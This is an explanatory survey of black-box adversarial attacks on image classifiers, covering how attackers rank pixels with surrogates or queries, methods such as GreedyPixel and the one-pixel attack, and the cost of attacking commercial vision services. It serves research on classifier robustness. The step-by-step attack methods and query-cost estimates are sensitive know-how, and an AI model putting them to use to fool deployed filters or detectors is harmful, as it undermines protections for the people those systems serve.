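# Black-box attacks on image classifiers that learn which pixels to change

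## Fooling an image classifier through its answers alone

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "traffic light". In a black-box attack, an attacker tries to make the classifier mislabel a picture without access to the classifier's inner workings. The attacker alters the picture slightly, submits it, reads the answer, and alters it again. Each submitted picture, together with its answer, is a query. The classifier under attack is called the target model here and the victim in many papers.

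Most pixels barely affect the answer, so an attacker who alters them blindly wastes most queries. One group of attacks uses a model on the attacker's own computer to decide which pixels to try first. This model may be another classifier, a running estimate built from the answers so far, or a small neural network that learns by trial and reward (reinforcement learning).

### From pixels to scores

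The classifier receives a colour image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. They run from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after rescaling. A neural network turns the grid into one number for each class, called a logit, which can have any size and sign. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. "Score" can mean either the logit or the probability.

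An adversarial example is an image that closely resembles an ordinary one but gets a different prediction from the classifier. If the original shows a cat, a person still recognises a cat in the altered version. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers had fooled spam filters in a similar way by 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to make adversarial examples for neural networks.

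### What the attacker knows and wants

The 2013 methods needed white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model, including its weights. With the weights, an attacker can compute the gradient, a list of how fast the score would change if each number in the image changed slightly. The gradient shows at once which pixels matter. A black-box attacker can't compute the gradient and must estimate it, use one from another model, or do without. NIST also recognises grey-box attacks, where the attacker knows part of this information, such as the architecture but not the weights.

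Black-box attacks differ in how much of the classifier's output the attacker sees. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the class probabilities or some other confidence score. In a label-only attack (also "decision-based" or "hard-label"), the attacker sees only the top class. Some real services fall in between. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gave the example of Google Cloud Vision, which returned confidence scores for only some of the top classes. Google Photos attached labels without scores.

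An attack needs far more queries when the classifier returns only a label, without scores. Ilyas and colleagues attacked one classifier under three levels of access, each time trying to force a randomly chosen wrong class. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all the class probabilities, 49,624 with only the top class and its probability, and about 2.7 million with only the label. Part of that gap is due to the methods of 2018, since *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) puts label-only attacks at up to tens of thousands of queries. But Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, still rate score-based attacks as typically more query-efficient and more successful.

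The attacks by Ilyas and colleagues were targeted, meaning the attacker chooses in advance which wrong class the classifier should predict. An untargeted attack only has to move the prediction off the true class. Every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, so the targeted task is harder, and query counts for the two are not comparable.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, use the term "threat model" to cover the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge and the changes the rules allow. Papers differ on how to classify an attacker who has a surrogate model, which is a classifier held locally and used as a stand-in for the target. Croce and colleagues treat access to a similar surrogate as a more permissive setting than their own, while Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, call their attack black-box although a surrogate guides it. The label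 matters less than how much the surrogate helps, which depends on how closely it resembles the target, as *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) notes. Some attackers train a surrogate on the target's answers, but Suya, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers*, warn that this may take a very large number of training examples.

Most of this work happens in laboratories. Ilyas and colleagues fooled Google's commercial service, but the real-world attackers that NIST describes use cruder methods. In one case, researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything.

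### Counting pixels or capping each change

An attack needs a limit on how much it may alter the image, or the attacker could simply submit a different picture. The L0 count is the number of pixels that change. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value. A grey image of 3 by 3 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, shows how far apart the two can be:

| Image | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | L0 count | L-infinity size |
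|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120, 120, 120 | 120, 200, 120 | 120, 120, 120 | – | – |
| One pixel blacked out | 120, 120, 120 | 120, 0, 120 | 120, 120, 120 | 1 | 200 |
| Every pixel nudged | 124, 116, 124 | 116, 204, 116 | 124, 116, 124 | 9 | 4 |

A rule that at most one pixel may change allows the blackout but forbids the nudges, while a rule that each value may change by at most 4 does the reverse. Attacks that limit the number of changed pixels are called sparse attacks, and their few changes are often glaring. Bounded dense attacks may change every pixel, but each only by a small amount, epsilon.

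Papers usually give epsilon on the 0-to-1 scale, so a change of 4 brightness steps is 4/255. Wang and colleagues set that limit in their bounded tests, while Ilyas and colleagues allowed 0.05, or about 13 steps. For sparse attacks on larger images, Croce and colleagues allowed changes to 50 or 150 pixels. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested its defence against attacks that change 100 or 300 pixels.

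Some researchers count changed pixels and others count changed values. A colour pixel holds three values, one each for red, green and blue, so a limit of 50 pixels permits up to 150 changed values. Croce and colleagues treat the two as separate threat models that are not directly comparable.

### One number to push down

To judge whether a change helped, a score-based attacker condenses the scores into a single number. The usual choice is the margin loss:

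L(x) = s(x, y) − max s(x, t), where the maximum runs over every class t other than y.

In the formula x is the image, y its true class and s(x, y) the score of that class. While L is positive, the true class leads. Once L falls below zero, another class has overtaken it and an untargeted attack has succeeded. Suppose a classifier knows only cats, dogs and foxes, and the picture shows a cat:

| Image | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Probabilities | Margin loss | Prediction |
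|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.10 | 0.66 − 0.24 = 0.42 | cat |
| After one change | 1.6, 1.4, 0.1 | 0.49, 0.40, 0.11 | 0.49 − 0.40 = 0.09 | cat |
| After a second change | 1.1, 1.5, 0.1 | 0.35, 0.52, 0.13 | 0.35 − 0.52 = −0.17 | dog |

The middle row shows why label-only attacks need more queries. The first change brought the image more than halfway to being misclassified, but an attacker who sees only labels gets "cat" both before and after it, so has no reason to keep the change.

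Wang and colleagues compute the margin from logits, which would give 1.0, 0.2 and −0.4 in the table. This margin always has the same sign as one computed from probabilities, because softmax keeps the classes in the same order. Targeted attacks need a different loss because they must make the classifier choose a particular class, not any wrong class. Croce and colleagues use cross-entropy, which falls as the probability of the target class rises.

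Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, describe the standard score-based attack as a loop. The attacker proposes an altered image within the limit, queries the classifier with it, and keeps it if its margin loss is lower than the best so far. The loop ends when the loss drops below zero or the queries run out. The description doesn't specify how to generate each proposal, which may itself take several queries. An attacker can use a learned choice of pixels for this step.

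### Why queries are scarce

NIST calls reducing the number of queries the primary challenge in black-box settings. The obvious reason is to save money, but at current prices this is a weak reason for an attack on a single image. In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues cited a commercial detector of explicit images that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries, or $2,400 for a million-query attack. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists label detection at $1.50 per 1,000 images, after a free first 1,000 each month, and AWS's *Amazon Rekognition* page lists $1 per 1,000. At these rates, 10,000 queries cost between $10 and $15.

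Rate limits hardly slow such an attack either. Google Cloud allows 1,800 label-detection requests a minute by default, enough for 10,000 queries in under six minutes. An attack takes longer and costs more if the attacker wants thousands of adversarial images or gets only labels. At the same price and rate, the 2.7 million queries of the 2018 label-only attack would take 25 hours and cost about $4,050.

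The risk of detection is harder to reduce. An attack sends many nearly identical images, and an operator who keeps past queries can look for them. Suya and colleagues based their work on the premise that each query costs money or risks detection. In their example of a spam filter, each query means sending an email and perhaps losing the account that sent it. Fu and colleagues similarly note that detectors that check past queries force an attacker to use fewer queries, even if the attack takes longer.

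The query budget is the maximum number of queries an attack may make for one image before it counts as failed. The success rate is the share of correctly classified test images that the attack makes the target model misclassify within that budget. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the chosen class. Some papers instead report robust error, the share of all test images misclassified under attack, including those the model already got wrong. If a model misclassifies 20 of 100 images without an attack and the attack flips 60 of the other 80, the success rate is 75% and the robust error is 80%.

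### The families of attack

Researchers have tried many ways to find an adversarial image without the target's gradient:

- A transfer attack makes the adversarial image on a surrogate and sends it to the target unchanged.
- Gradient estimation queries slightly altered copies of the image and infers from the differences in score which direction lowers the loss fastest.
- Random search tries random changes and keeps those that lower the loss.
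- Genetic algorithms maintain a population of altered images and breed new ones from the most successful.
- Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the answers so far and uses it to choose the next query.
- Query-and-transfer attacks take their guidance from a surrogate and correct it with the target's answers.
- Generator-based attacks train a network beforehand to produce the altered image directly.
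- Reinforcement-learning attacks train a policy, a rule that picks the next change to the image.

Attacks that learn which pixels to change fall under more than one item on this list. They all use a pixel ranking, an ordering of the pixels by their expected effect on the target's output. In some attacks the ranking is an explicit list, also known as a priority map; in others it is implicit in the choices of a policy.

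### Test images and query caps

Studies of these attacks often use two public image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, for a total of 1,024 pixels and 3,072 colour values. The standard ImageNet test has 1,000 classes, and researchers usually resize or crop its photographs to 224 by 224, which gives 50,176 pixels and 150,528 values. A limit of 10 pixels is therefore about 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, while 50 pixels are only 0.1% of an ImageNet image. The target is typically a pretrained network that researchers run on their own machines and treat as if it were remote, so in most experiments nobody pays for the queries or monitors them.

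Croce and colleagues stopped their ImageNet attacks at 10,000 queries per image. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) planned their search schedule for the same number of steps. Wang and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries, and Ilyas and colleagues allowed up to a million for some attacks. A larger budget gives an attack more chances to succeed, so a success rate is hard to interpret without its query limit.

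The test sets are often small. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 images from each dataset, Croce and colleagues used 500 from ImageNet, and *Random Logit Scaling* used 200 from ImageNet for its sparse attacks. A success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points on 1,000 images and seven on 200. Even the cap of 20,000 queries allows less than one query for every two pixels of an ImageNet image.

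## Why the choice of pixels sets the number of queries

An attacker who doesn't know which pixels matter can test them all. The textbook method is the finite difference. For each colour value, the attacker submits one copy of the image with that value raised by a tiny amount h and another with it lowered by h, then computes

slope ≈ (L(raised copy) − L(lowered copy)) / 2h,

where L is the margin loss. The slopes together make up the gradient, at a price of two queries per value. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, calculated that a full scan of a 299 by 299 image would take 536,406 queries, and judged that impractical. A 224 by 224 image still takes 301,056 queries. At Google Cloud's list price and default rate limit, that comes to about $450 and nearly three hours. It also yields the gradient at only one point, and the slopes shift as soon as the attacker changes the image.

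The attacker can also try changes directly, without estimating slopes, and keep the ones that help. Wang and colleagues move each of a pixel's three colour values up or down by the full epsilon, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the pixel and takes eight queries.

| Image size | Pixels | Colour values | Finite-difference scan | Eight colours at every pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 1,024 | 3,072 | 6,144 | 8,192 |
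| 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 12,288 | 24,576 | 32,768 |
| 224 × 224 (ImageNet) | 50,176 | 150,528 | 301,056 | 401,408 |

With a budget of 20,000 queries, an attacker can try every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image more than twice, but only 2,500 pixels, or 5%, of the ImageNet image. So on small images the order of the pixels mostly affects how soon the attack succeeds, while on large ones it determines which pixels the attacker tries.

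### What one pixel is worth

The gradient, if the attacker had it, would give an estimate of each pixel's value in advance. Write g_R, g_G and g_B for the slopes of the margin loss at a pixel's red, green and blue values. The attacker may move each value by epsilon and picks the direction that lowers the loss, so

largest drop in L ≈ ε × (|g_R| + |g_G| + |g_B|).

Suppose the slopes for red, green and blue are −2, 0.5 and 1, and epsilon is 4/255, or about 0.016. The attacker raises red and lowers green and blue by epsilon, which reduces the loss by about 0.016 × 3.5 = 0.055. Closing a margin of 1.0 would take 19 such pixels. Changing the pixels with the largest estimated reduction first lowers the loss fastest, as long as the estimate holds.

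The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, which is reasonable for small changes in pixel values but doubtful for the large ones that sparse attacks make. In the successful attacks reported in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), the colour values of the single altered pixel changed by 123 to 158 brightness levels on average, more than thirty times an epsilon of 4.

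The estimate also fails when the effect of one pixel depends on the value of another. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes a toy network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs, which is 1 only if both are 1. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 lifted the output from 0.11 to 0.95. With the first input near 0, the output hardly responded to the second. An attacker who starts from two zeros and ranks inputs by slope would rate both as nearly useless, although changing both flips the answer. An attack that tests one pixel at a time and keeps only the changes that help can miss such a pair.

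Saturated scores, in which one class takes nearly all the probability, can also hide useful pixels from the attacker. Classifiers often give such scores to ordinary pictures. Suppose there are only two classes and the cat's logit leads by 10, which gives it a probability of 0.99995. A pixel change that cuts the lead to 9 is a tenth of the way to success, but it lowers the probability only to 0.99988. A service that rounds to three decimals returns 1.000 both times, so the attacker discards the pixel. Chen and colleagues take the logarithm of the probabilities, which recovers the lead exactly, but no formula can recover digits that the service has rounded away. Papernot and colleagues could see inside the network, and they took their slopes from the layer before the probabilities because the final layer distorted the slopes.

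### Ten pixels in different orders

A small linear example, with no interactions or saturation, shows how much the order can matter. The image has ten grey pixels and a margin loss of 0.74. The best allowed change to each pixel lowers the loss by a fixed amount:

| Pixel | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in L | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

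The attacker tries each pixel brighter and darker and keeps the better version, so each pixel takes two queries. Pixels A, B and C together lower the loss by 0.75, which is just enough for the attack to succeed. All three are necessary, because without C the other nine pixels together lower it by only 0.73.

| Order | Pixels tried | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| True ranking (A, B, C) | 3 | 6 |
| Partly wrong ranking (A, D, B, E, C) | 5 | 10 |
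| Random order, on average | 8.25 | 16.5 |
| Scan all ten first, then change A, B and C at once | 10 | 21 |

The random figure is the average position of the last of three given items in a shuffled list of ten, which is 3 × 11 / 4 = 8.25. An inexact ranking can still be useful. Swapping A and C adds no queries, and even with two weak pixels near the top, the attacker uses about 40% fewer queries than with a random order. Mistakes are more serious in a sparse attack. If only three pixels can be changed, the attacker with the partly wrong ranking has to undo D and E before C can help.

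The full scan uses the most queries, even more than attacking without knowing which pixels matter. Measuring pixels on the target therefore saves queries only if the attacker can measure a few and infer the rest, for example because influential pixels lie close together.

The number of queries a ranking saves depends on how unequal the pixels are. If all ten were worth 0.093, the same total, every order would take eight pixels and 16 queries. *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2018) argues that earlier attacks needed many queries because the pixels of a natural photograph differ greatly in their effect, so an attacker may have to query all of them to learn their roles. Its attack started from a uniform grey image, where all pixels should matter about equally, and reached any chosen ImageNet class with 1,701 queries on average. Part of the saving came from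 repeating one small patch of noise across the whole image. The resulting image doesn't pass for an ordinary photograph, so it is useful only to an attacker who doesn't care how it looks.

The example also exaggerates the value of trying pixels in the right order, because the attack must change three particular pixels. In real images many different sets may work, and when almost any set works, ranking the pixels saves few queries. *Pixle* (Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini, 2022) copied randomly chosen pixels to random places in the image and kept the copies that lowered the true class's score, without learning which pixels matter. It succeeded on every test image against two CIFAR-10 classifiers, averaging 119 queries and 27 changed pixels per image against one, and 80 queries and 20 changed pixels against the other. A tight limit on changed pixels would have made the task harder.

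### Early ways of finding the pixels that matter

The first of these rankings needed full access to the network. Papernot and colleagues scored each input value by its slopes, in what they called an adversarial saliency map. Write a for the slope of the target class's output at that value and b for the sum of the slopes of all other classes. The score is

S = a × |b|, or 0 if a is negative or b is positive.

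A pixel value gets a nonzero score only if increasing it raises the target class's output without raising the combined output of the other classes. Very few single pixels passed this strict test, so the attack looked for pairs. Suppose one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each scores zero alone, but their sums are 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair scores 26.6. The pair passes because the slopes add up, not because the pixels interact. On 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits, the attack made the classifier output the chosen wrong digit in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts, and the successful attempts changed about 32 of the 784 pixels.

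The following year Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, removed the need for access to the target's internals by training a substitute model on the target's labels. They drew 100 digits by hand and had a commercial service, MetaMind, label them. They trained the substitute on these labels, then copied each image, shifted the copy in the direction that changed the substitute's output fastest, and sent the copies to MetaMind for labelling. Repeating this process six times, doubling the set each time, gave 6,400 labelled images. The substitute recognised only 67% of real test digits, but 78.7% of the adversarial images made with it also fooled MetaMind. With a second substitute, which started from 150 real test digits, 84.2% of the adversarial images fooled MetaMind.

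The paper describes how an attacker can compute a saliency map on such a substitute without sending the target another query. The MetaMind results don't test this, though, because they came from the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same amount. In a separate comparison on a local target, Papernot and colleagues found that examples from the two methods transferred about equally well for changes of similar size.

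*Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) measures pixel importance by querying the classifier, without using a second network. Its local search begins with a random tenth of the pixels. It perturbs each one separately, reads the probability of the true class, and alters the five pixels that lower it most. Each later round tests only pixels in small squares around the five just altered, on the assumption that influential pixels cluster. The search runs for up to 150 rounds. Successful attacks on ImageNet classifiers changed about half a percent of the pixels or less.

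The savings in queries are less clear because they reported seconds per image instead of query counts. Testing a tenth of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image already takes 5,017 queries, and by their bound each later round takes up to 500 more, so an attack that ran to the end could use about 80,000. A full scan would take far more queries than that, but the limits in later work are far lower.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also compared their chosen pixels with the true gradient. The top tenth of pixels by gradient contained 23% of the pixels that the search had picked, compared with 10% for a random choice. The search therefore picked high-gradient pixels more often than chance would, but more than three quarters of its picks lay outside the top tenth. Either the search missed better pixels or the gradient is a poor guide to changes as large as the ones it made, and the comparison can't show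 which.

Su and colleagues reduced the pixel limit to one and evolved the pixel's position and colour together. Each candidate is a list of five numbers, two for the position and three for the colour. The attack starts with 400 random candidates. In each generation, it combines existing candidates into 400 new ones, queries them all, and replaces a candidate if its offspring does better, for up to 100 generations. On average, this took 12,400 to 20,000 queries against three CIFAR-10 networks and 25,600 against an ImageNet network. For CIFAR-10, an exhaustive search over the eight colours made by setting each colour value to its minimum or maximum takes fewer queries, 8,192 to try them all at every pixel, although it would miss any attack that works only with a colour in between.

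The best-known success rates of the one-pixel attack, 64% to 73%, come from an altered version of CIFAR-10 with noisy and distorted pictures, some of which the networks already got wrong. The attack succeeded on 23% to 35% of correctly classified images from the original test set, and on 16% of 150 ImageNet images. Su and colleagues also tried random pixels and colours on the altered set, which worked on 50%, 42% and 16% of images for the three networks. They say both that this random search made 100 tries per image and that it used the same 80,000 evaluations as the evolutionary search, so it is hard to tell how much better the evolutionary search was.

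When Pomponi and colleagues retested the method with five pixels and about 5,100 queries, it fooled two CIFAR-10 classifiers on 65% and 85% of images. The rates fell to 21% and 32% on 64 by 64 images, and the method fooled one ImageNet classifier on 48%. The drop is consistent with the same number of queries having to scan many more pixels, but the classifiers and the number of classes also changed.

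### Four sources of a ranking

Later attacks rank the pixels in one of four ways, which differ in what the attacker needs beforehand and when the attacker queries the classifier.

| Source of the ranking | What the attacker needs | Queries spent on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A surrogate classifier | A local classifier that resembles the target | None, if the attacker already has one |
| The target's replies on this image | Informative replies, usually scores | All come out of this image's budget |
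| A network trained on this image | The same replies, plus computing time for every image | All come out of this image's budget |
| A policy trained on many images | A training set and a classifier to practise on | Most come before the attack, during training |

An attacker can often use a public classifier as the surrogate, which takes no queries to train but may rank pixels differently from the target. Training a substitute on the target's answers does take queries, but only once. Papernot and colleagues trained theirs with 6,400 queries and used it on 10,000 test images, which works out to less than one query per image.

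The two middle sources require no such work in advance, and the target doesn't have to resemble another model, since all the information comes from the target. But the attacker has to start over with every new image. Chen and colleagues took an early step toward this approach by sampling more often from regions where their attack had already made large changes.

Training a policy takes queries, as training a substitute does. If training takes T queries and the trained policy then needs q queries per image, attacking N images takes an average of T/N + q queries per image. Suppose T is 100,000 and q is 200, while an untrained attack needs 1,000 queries per image. The policy breaks even at 125 images, and for a single image it needs far more queries than the untrained attack. An average that excludes training queries would be only 200. If the attacker trains the policy on a local classifier,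 the target's operator never sees the training queries, but the policy then has to work on a model it wasn't trained on.

Authors use the word "learned" for all of these, but inconsistently. Wang and colleagues call their attack "training-free" because it trains nothing new, although its ranking comes from an already trained classifier. In the same paper, they write that BruSLe, a rival sparse attack, "learns" its changes, although it trains no network and only updates a statistical estimate from the target's outputs.

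## Ranking pixels with a locally held classifier

An attacker who already holds a classifier for the same task can rank the pixels before querying the target, assuming that the pixels that matter to this surrogate also matter to the target. GreedyPixel (Wang et al., 2025) uses the surrogate only to order the pixels. Earlier attacks used the surrogate to select a region of the image, and one also copied the changes that fooled the surrogate.

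### How GreedyPixel works

GreedyPixel first computes the slope of the surrogate's margin loss with respect to each colour value in the image. It then adds the absolute values of each pixel's three slopes to get the pixel's importance, and sorts the pixels from most to least important.

With the order settled, the attack works through the list:

1. Take the next pixel and set aside any change it already carries.
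2. Make eight copies of the current image. In each, the pixel's red, green and blue values sit either epsilon above or epsilon below their original values, in one of the eight possible combinations.
3. Query the target with all eight copies and compute the margin loss of each.
4. If the best copy has a lower loss than the current image, keep it. Otherwise leave the pixel as it was.
5. Stop if the loss is below zero or the budget has run out. Otherwise move to the next pixel, returning to the top of the list after the last one.

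The surrogate is the only learned part of GreedyPixel, and it has no influence on steps 2 to 4. The attack tries every combination and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss based on the target's scores, even if the surrogate's gradients point the other way. A bad ranking therefore wastes queries but can't increase the loss.

Eight queries per pixel is a thorough test. If the effects of the three colours added up, four would be enough: one for each colour, to see whether raising its value raises or lowers the loss, and one for the best combination. The extra queries help only when the colours interact, but they don't have to take longer, because the attacker can send all eight at once.

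Trying only the extremes, plus or minus epsilon, is a shortcut. It is enough if the loss is linear in each value, because the best point is then at one end of the allowed range. To justify the shortcut, Wang and colleagues examined 1,000 adversarial examples made by AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that use the target's gradient. On CIFAR-10, 70% of the changes were at the limit, but on ImageNet only 42% were, so the shortcut has less support on larger images.

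A larger epsilon makes each pixel worth more. With a surrogate's ranking and a cap of 20,000 queries, the attack had these results against ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier:

| Epsilon (brightness levels) | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13,152 | 60.0% |
| 8 | 8,772 | 85.8% |
| 16 | 5,040 | 97.5% |
| 32 | 2,793 | 99.5% |
| 64 | 1,656 | 99.8% |
| 128 | 1,123 | 99.9% |
| 255 | 980 | 99.9% |

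If the loss were linear, doubling epsilon would halve the number of pixels needed. Raising epsilon from 16 to 32 comes close to this, reducing queries by 45%. Raising it from 128 to 255 reduces them by only 13%, partly because most colour values reach their minimum or maximum before they have changed by the full epsilon. At 255, the attack tries about 122 of the 50,176 pixels, so it is a sparse attack in practice, and it uses roughly as many queries as the specialised sparse attack BruSLe.

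### How much a fixed order saves

Wang and colleagues give several theoretical reasons for using a ranking. One is that it avoids repeats. An attacker who picks pixels at random, with replacement, keeps landing on pixels already tried. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after a person who buys sealed packets until the set is complete. The expected number of draws needed to see all M pixels is

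M × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M).

For the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image this comes to about 7,700 draws, whereas a list covers them all in 1,024 steps.

Any list without repeats provides that saving, even a shuffled one made without the surrogate, as the paper acknowledges. The saving is also much smaller in practice, because the attack rarely needs every pixel. With epsilon at 4/255, GreedyPixel fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on all test images with an average of 1,997 queries. That covers about 250 pixels, or a quarter of the image. Reaching 250 different pixels at random takes about 287 draws, which is 15% more. On an ImageNet image, where 20,000 queries cover 2,500 pixels, repeated draws would add less than 3%.

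### When the surrogate's gradient helps

The argument for a learned pixel order depends on how closely the surrogate's gradient matches the target's. If the two models are identical, their gradients give the same ranking.

For different models, Wang and colleagues measure the match at each pixel by the cosine of the angle between the two sets of slopes:

cos θ_p = (g_s(p) · g(p)) / (‖g_s(p)‖ × ‖g(p)‖).

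Here g_s(p) is the list of three slopes at pixel p on the surrogate, and g(p) is the same list on the target. The dot means multiplying matching slopes and adding the products. The double bars mean the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when the slopes point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The paper argues that the drop in the target's loss grows with epsilon × cos θ_p × importance, so the surrogate's pixel order beats a random one as long as the cosines are positive.

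This is the right condition for an attack that copies the surrogate's changes, but GreedyPixel doesn't copy them. It tests all eight combinations on the target, so it needs only the sizes of the slopes to agree from one pixel to the next. Three invented pixels show the difference:

| Pixel | Surrogate's slopes | Target's slopes | Cosine | Importance on surrogate | Largest drop on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
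| 1 | 2, 1, 1 | −2, −1, −1 | −1 | 4 | 4ε |
| 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.2ε |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2ε |

The surrogate correctly ranks pixel 1 first, although that pixel has the worst possible cosine. An attacker who copied the surrogate's change to pixel 1 would raise the target's loss by 4ε. The surrogate ranks pixels 2 and 3 in the wrong order, although both have perfect cosines.

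So a surrogate can be good for choosing which pixels to try even if it is poor for deciding how to change them. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this, since transfer attacks that relied on a surrogate without feedback from the target succeeded on at most about 12% of images.

### One pass is not always enough

The paper also states that after one full pass over the image, no change to a single pixel can lower the loss further, which would make the result a coordinate-wise optimum. This isn't true in general, because changing a later pixel can alter the best choice for an earlier one.

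Take an image with two grey pixels, A and B, and the following margin losses:

| | B raised | B unchanged | B lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A raised | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| A unchanged | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A lowered | −0.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The attack starts in the middle at 0.5. It first raises A, which brings the loss to 0.3, and then raises B, which brings it to 0.2. After this first pass, the image still has its original label. On the second pass, lowering A brings the loss to −0.2 now that B has changed, and the attack succeeds.

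The paper's own results include cases where one pass did not reach an optimum. A full pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries, and if one pass always reached an optimum, no attack could succeed after that point. The success rate rose from 99.6% with a cap of 10,000 queries to 100% with a cap of 15,000, so the attack succeeded on about four of the 1,000 images only during the second pass.

The claim does hold once a full pass changes nothing. The attack must eventually reach such a pass if it keeps going, because there are only finitely many combinations and each accepted change lowers the loss. Even then, changing two pixels together might lower the loss further. Wang and colleagues say that repeated passes come close to the best combination, but a CIFAR-10 image has more than 10^924 combinations of raised and lowered values, so nobody can check this by trying them all.

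Most attacks end before completing the first pass. The average CIFAR-10 attack ends a quarter of the way through, and an attack on a 224 by 224 image runs out of queries long before the pass is complete. With larger budgets, the success rate on 224 by 224 images levelled off at around 100,000 queries, or 12,500 pixels.

### Refreshing the ranking

The ranking becomes outdated as the attack changes pixels, so GreedyPixel can optionally recompute it after every N pixels and start again from the top. The printed pseudocode passes the original image to the ranking step each time, which would give the same order. Recomputing can only have an effect if the attacker ranks the altered image, and the results suggest that the experiments used the altered image.

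The experiments compared refreshing with a simpler rule that keeps the first ranking and goes over the same top share of pixels repeatedly. They tested both on CIFAR-10, using the surrogate's gradient and then the target's own:

| Rule | Success with target's gradient | Success with surrogate's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of pixels only | 50.3% | 29.9% |
| Top 30% only | 90.3% | 86.1% |
| Top 50% only | 98.6% | 97.6% |
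| New ranking every 100 pixels | 97.4% | 40.0% |
| New ranking every 300 pixels | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| New ranking every 500 pixels | 100% | 98.8% |
| One ranking, all pixels | 100% | 100% |

The top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image is 102 pixels, about as many as the attack tries between refreshes when N is 100. With the target's own gradient, refreshing the ranking at that rate raised success from 50.3% to 97.4%. The pixels that matter must therefore shift considerably as the image changes, so a ranking made once doesn't stay optimal, even if it comes from the target.

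With the surrogate's gradient, the same refresh raised success only from 29.9% to 40.0%. A likely reason is that changes chosen to fool another model barely affect the surrogate, so each new list starts with much the same pixels as the last. The 20,000-query cap, which the tests with the target's gradient didn't have, is a less likely cause because it allows about 25 rounds of 100 pixels.

Never refreshing gave the highest success rate in both columns. What refreshing offers is a slightly cleaner image, because the attack touches fewer pixels.

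The first three rows also compare the two rankings. When the attack is restricted to the top 10% of pixels, it does much worse with the surrogate's ranking than with the target's. The gap is about four percentage points at 30% and one at 50%. The surrogate is good at finding the part of the image that matters but worse at finding the best pixels within it.

### Which surrogate to use

All the surrogates in these experiments had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary pictures so that it resists attack. Wang and colleagues chose these networks because their gradients concentrate on edges and textures. The team expected pixels in those areas to influence many classifiers, and expected people to overlook small changes to them.

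A small user study is consistent with the second expectation. Ten people compared 50 original images with altered versions. With the surrogate's ranking, 47 of the 50 altered CIFAR-10 images passed as unchanged, compared with 43 with the target's own gradient. On ImageNet, 49 passed with either method. When epsilon was unlimited, only 2 CIFAR-10 images and 18 ImageNet images passed.

The paper plots loss against iterations for three pixel orders. The loss fell fastest with the target's gradient, more slowly with an adversarially trained surrogate and slowest with a random order. This supports using a surrogate, but the comparison omits an ordinary pretrained classifier, the surrogate an attacker could most easily get. The experiments used random orders in its place, which assumes that an ordinary classifier ranks pixels no better than chance. That is doubtful, since earlier attacks had already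 used ordinary classifiers to reduce the number of queries.

### Borrowing a region and a head start

*Local Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a surrogate model to choose which region of the image to attack and to make a first attempt at the attack. The 2023 journal version calls this "dual transferability" because the method relies on both explanations and adversarial examples carrying over from one model to another.

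The region comes from Grad-CAM, a method for showing which parts of an image a classifier relies on. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM gives each map A_b a weight α_b, the average slope of the class's score with respect to the cells of that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

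saliency = max(0, Σ α_b A_b).
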